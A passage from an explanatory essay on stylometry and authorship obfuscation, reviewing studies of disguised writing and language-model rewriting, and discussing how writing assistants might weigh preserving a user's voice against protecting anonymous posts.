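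The missing control group is a problem here too. Most people would probably use simpler words to describe their street than to write a research paper, and a story about someone's day needs "he" or "she". The measurements therefore can't separate deliberate changes from those caused by the task.

There is even less evidence about what people leave unchanged when they disguise their style. The neural network, which relied on sentence length, word length and readability, did no better than guessing on the obfuscated essays, while the support vector machine still did slightly better. Some identifying traits may have survived in the function words, punctuation marks and letter sequences that only the support vector machine counted. This would fit the traditional view that people choose function words unconsciously. In the replication, however, the same kind of program did no better than guessing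 with 20 candidates, so whatever survives in 500 words may be too little to identify the writer.

Keeping up a disguise for years seems harder. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt studied *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, a blog whose supposed Syrian author was an American man, Thomas MacMaster. Ordinary stylometry worked better on such long-running deceptions than on the short disguised essays. This could be because a long blog gives the program more text, or because the writer's attention lapses. A single hoax can't show which, but it suggests that a writer who can disguise one short essay may not be able to keep up the disguise over hundreds of posts.

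Disguise may also leave its own traces. Afroz and colleagues trained a program to tell disguised texts from normal ones that reached an F1 of 0.966. But nearly all the disguised texts were about neighbourhoods or daily routines, so the program may partly have been detecting the assigned topics. Juola (2019), in *Is “Fake” a Writing Style?*, found imitation harder to detect. His method wrongly classified 10% to 15% of natural writing as imitation and often classified imitations as natural.

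### Rewriting by language models

Writers who lack the time or skill to disguise their style can have a language model do it. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed older automatic methods in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* and concluded that the methods could not reliably hide the author while preserving the meaning.

Newer models disguise style better on average, but not for everyone. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, asked two models to paraphrase texts by 25 reviewers and bloggers to hide who wrote them. They trained a separate authorship verifier for each person. The verifiers' average F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.63 when GPT-4 did the rewriting and to 0.50 with a small Llama model. With the same GPT-4 prompt, the score for one film reviewer dropped from 0.99 to 0.01, while another's barely moved, from 1.00 to 0.98. The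 researchers then identified each person's most revealing feature and told the model to change it, which reduced the unevenness but did not remove it. They did not measure whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, so the Llama model may have hidden people better only because it changed more of what they said.

*I Am No One* measured both how well rewriting hides an author and how well it preserves meaning. In its method, a small language model rewrites a text to remove the traits listed in a description of the author's style. This reduced the F1 of an attribution program from 0.66 to 0.26 on texts by ten bloggers, and from 0.77 to 0.21 on texts by nine reviewers. The rewrites' similarity in meaning to the originals was about 0.70, where 1 means identical. With a different model doing the rewriting, similarity rose to 0.82 for the blogs and 0.89 for the reviews, but F1 also rose, to 0.49 and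 0.48. The style description added little privacy, since F1 was 0.24 for the blogs and 0.23 for the reviews when the model was told only to write neutrally.

In one example of the lost similarity, a blogger's phrase "an interesting article on human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns" in the rewritten post. The new phrase is grammatical, but it loses the blogger's bluntness and the actual subject of the article.

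These tests also assume an investigator who does not expect disguise. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) had already criticised earlier work for this assumption in *A Girl Has A Name, And It’s*. An investigator who does expect disguise could run the candidates' known texts through the same rewriting tool and train a program on the results. In *I Am No One*, retraining the program on rewritten reviews raised its F1 from 0.21 to 0.35. The defence still helped, but about a quarter of its apparent protection had depended on the investigator not knowing about it.

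### Facts that survive rewriting

Some models can name an author from one text without retraining. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their style harder to identify while keeping the content, then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 who had written the originals.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
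| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting removed well over half of the correct answers for the unpublished reviews but only about a tenth for the papers. A paraphrase keeps a paper's method and results, just as it keeps a story's plot. Rewriting also protected famous writers less. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 of the stories. It named 32 of them from the original text and, on average, 27.5 from the rewritten versions. Desai and colleagues did not repeat the test with Claude Fable 5.2, the best at naming authors of the models they studied.

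Rewriting the nurse's post could remove "whilst" and the double spaces, but it would leave the children's ward, the twins and the bees. She can drop the bees without weakening her complaint, though she may have to keep the children's ward if the complaint is about how few nurses work there at night. An assistant could point out both details, but only she can judge which one the post needs.

### Preserving a voice or hiding it

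An assistant can't fully preserve a user's voice and hide the user's identity in the same text. A model can use a description of someone's style either to imitate that style or to identify what to remove, as the method in *I Am No One* does. Developers therefore have to decide whether the assistant should preserve or disguise a user's style, or let the user decide.

The same person may want to write recognisably in some texts and not in others. Ana might want her professional blog to sound like her and her anonymous posts about an illness to sound like nobody in particular. An assistant can't infer this preference from her writing samples, because it concerns who might recognise her. It may not be able to infer it from her request either, if she only asks it to tidy up a post.

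Assistants have reason to preserve a writer's voice by default, because most people sign most of what they write, and a neutral rewrite can lose some of their meaning as well as their tone. But making an anonymous post recognisable is a more serious mistake than making a blog post too bland. Ana can ask for another draft of a bland post, whereas she may not find out that an anonymous one is recognisable until someone has connected it to her, and deleting it won't remove it from copies or from models already trained on it. This favours asking the user whenever a text seems meant for a pseudonymous account. Always defaulting to a neutral style would be crude, and it might make users feel safer than they are, because the facts left in the text could still identify them.

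When asking Ana whether to keep her voice, the assistant would need to tell her that her style could help someone link the post to her blog, and that a neutral version would still mention her diagnosis and her town. It could highlight such details before she decides. It could also show her the original and the rewrite side by side, so that she notices if "stupidity" has become "behavior patterns".

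An average success rate would be a poor guide for a reviewer who wants to disguise her style, since the same prompt hid some reviewers almost completely and others hardly at all. It would be better to test an authorship verifier on her own earlier texts before and after rewriting. The result would apply only to that verifier, and a newer one might still recognise her.

She would also need to know where the rewriting happens. Wang and colleagues warn people at high risk not to use online translation services to disguise their writing, because the service or someone monitoring the connection could learn who sent the text. An online assistant carries the same risk, since it would receive the anonymous post along with her account details. A model running on her own computer avoids this, and the one in *I Am No One*, with three billion parameters, is small enough for many laptops.

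Some users might instead want the assistant to write in another voice. An invented persona at least avoids the risk of framing a real person. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites text through a series of personas. It quotes an earlier conclusion that impersonation by language models "erodes the assumption" that an author's stylistic fingerprint is stable and hard to forge. If so, a stylistic match also becomes weaker evidence against a real author. The nurse could more plausibly deny having written the complaint, but if the imitation resembled a colleague's writing, that colleague might have to deny it too.
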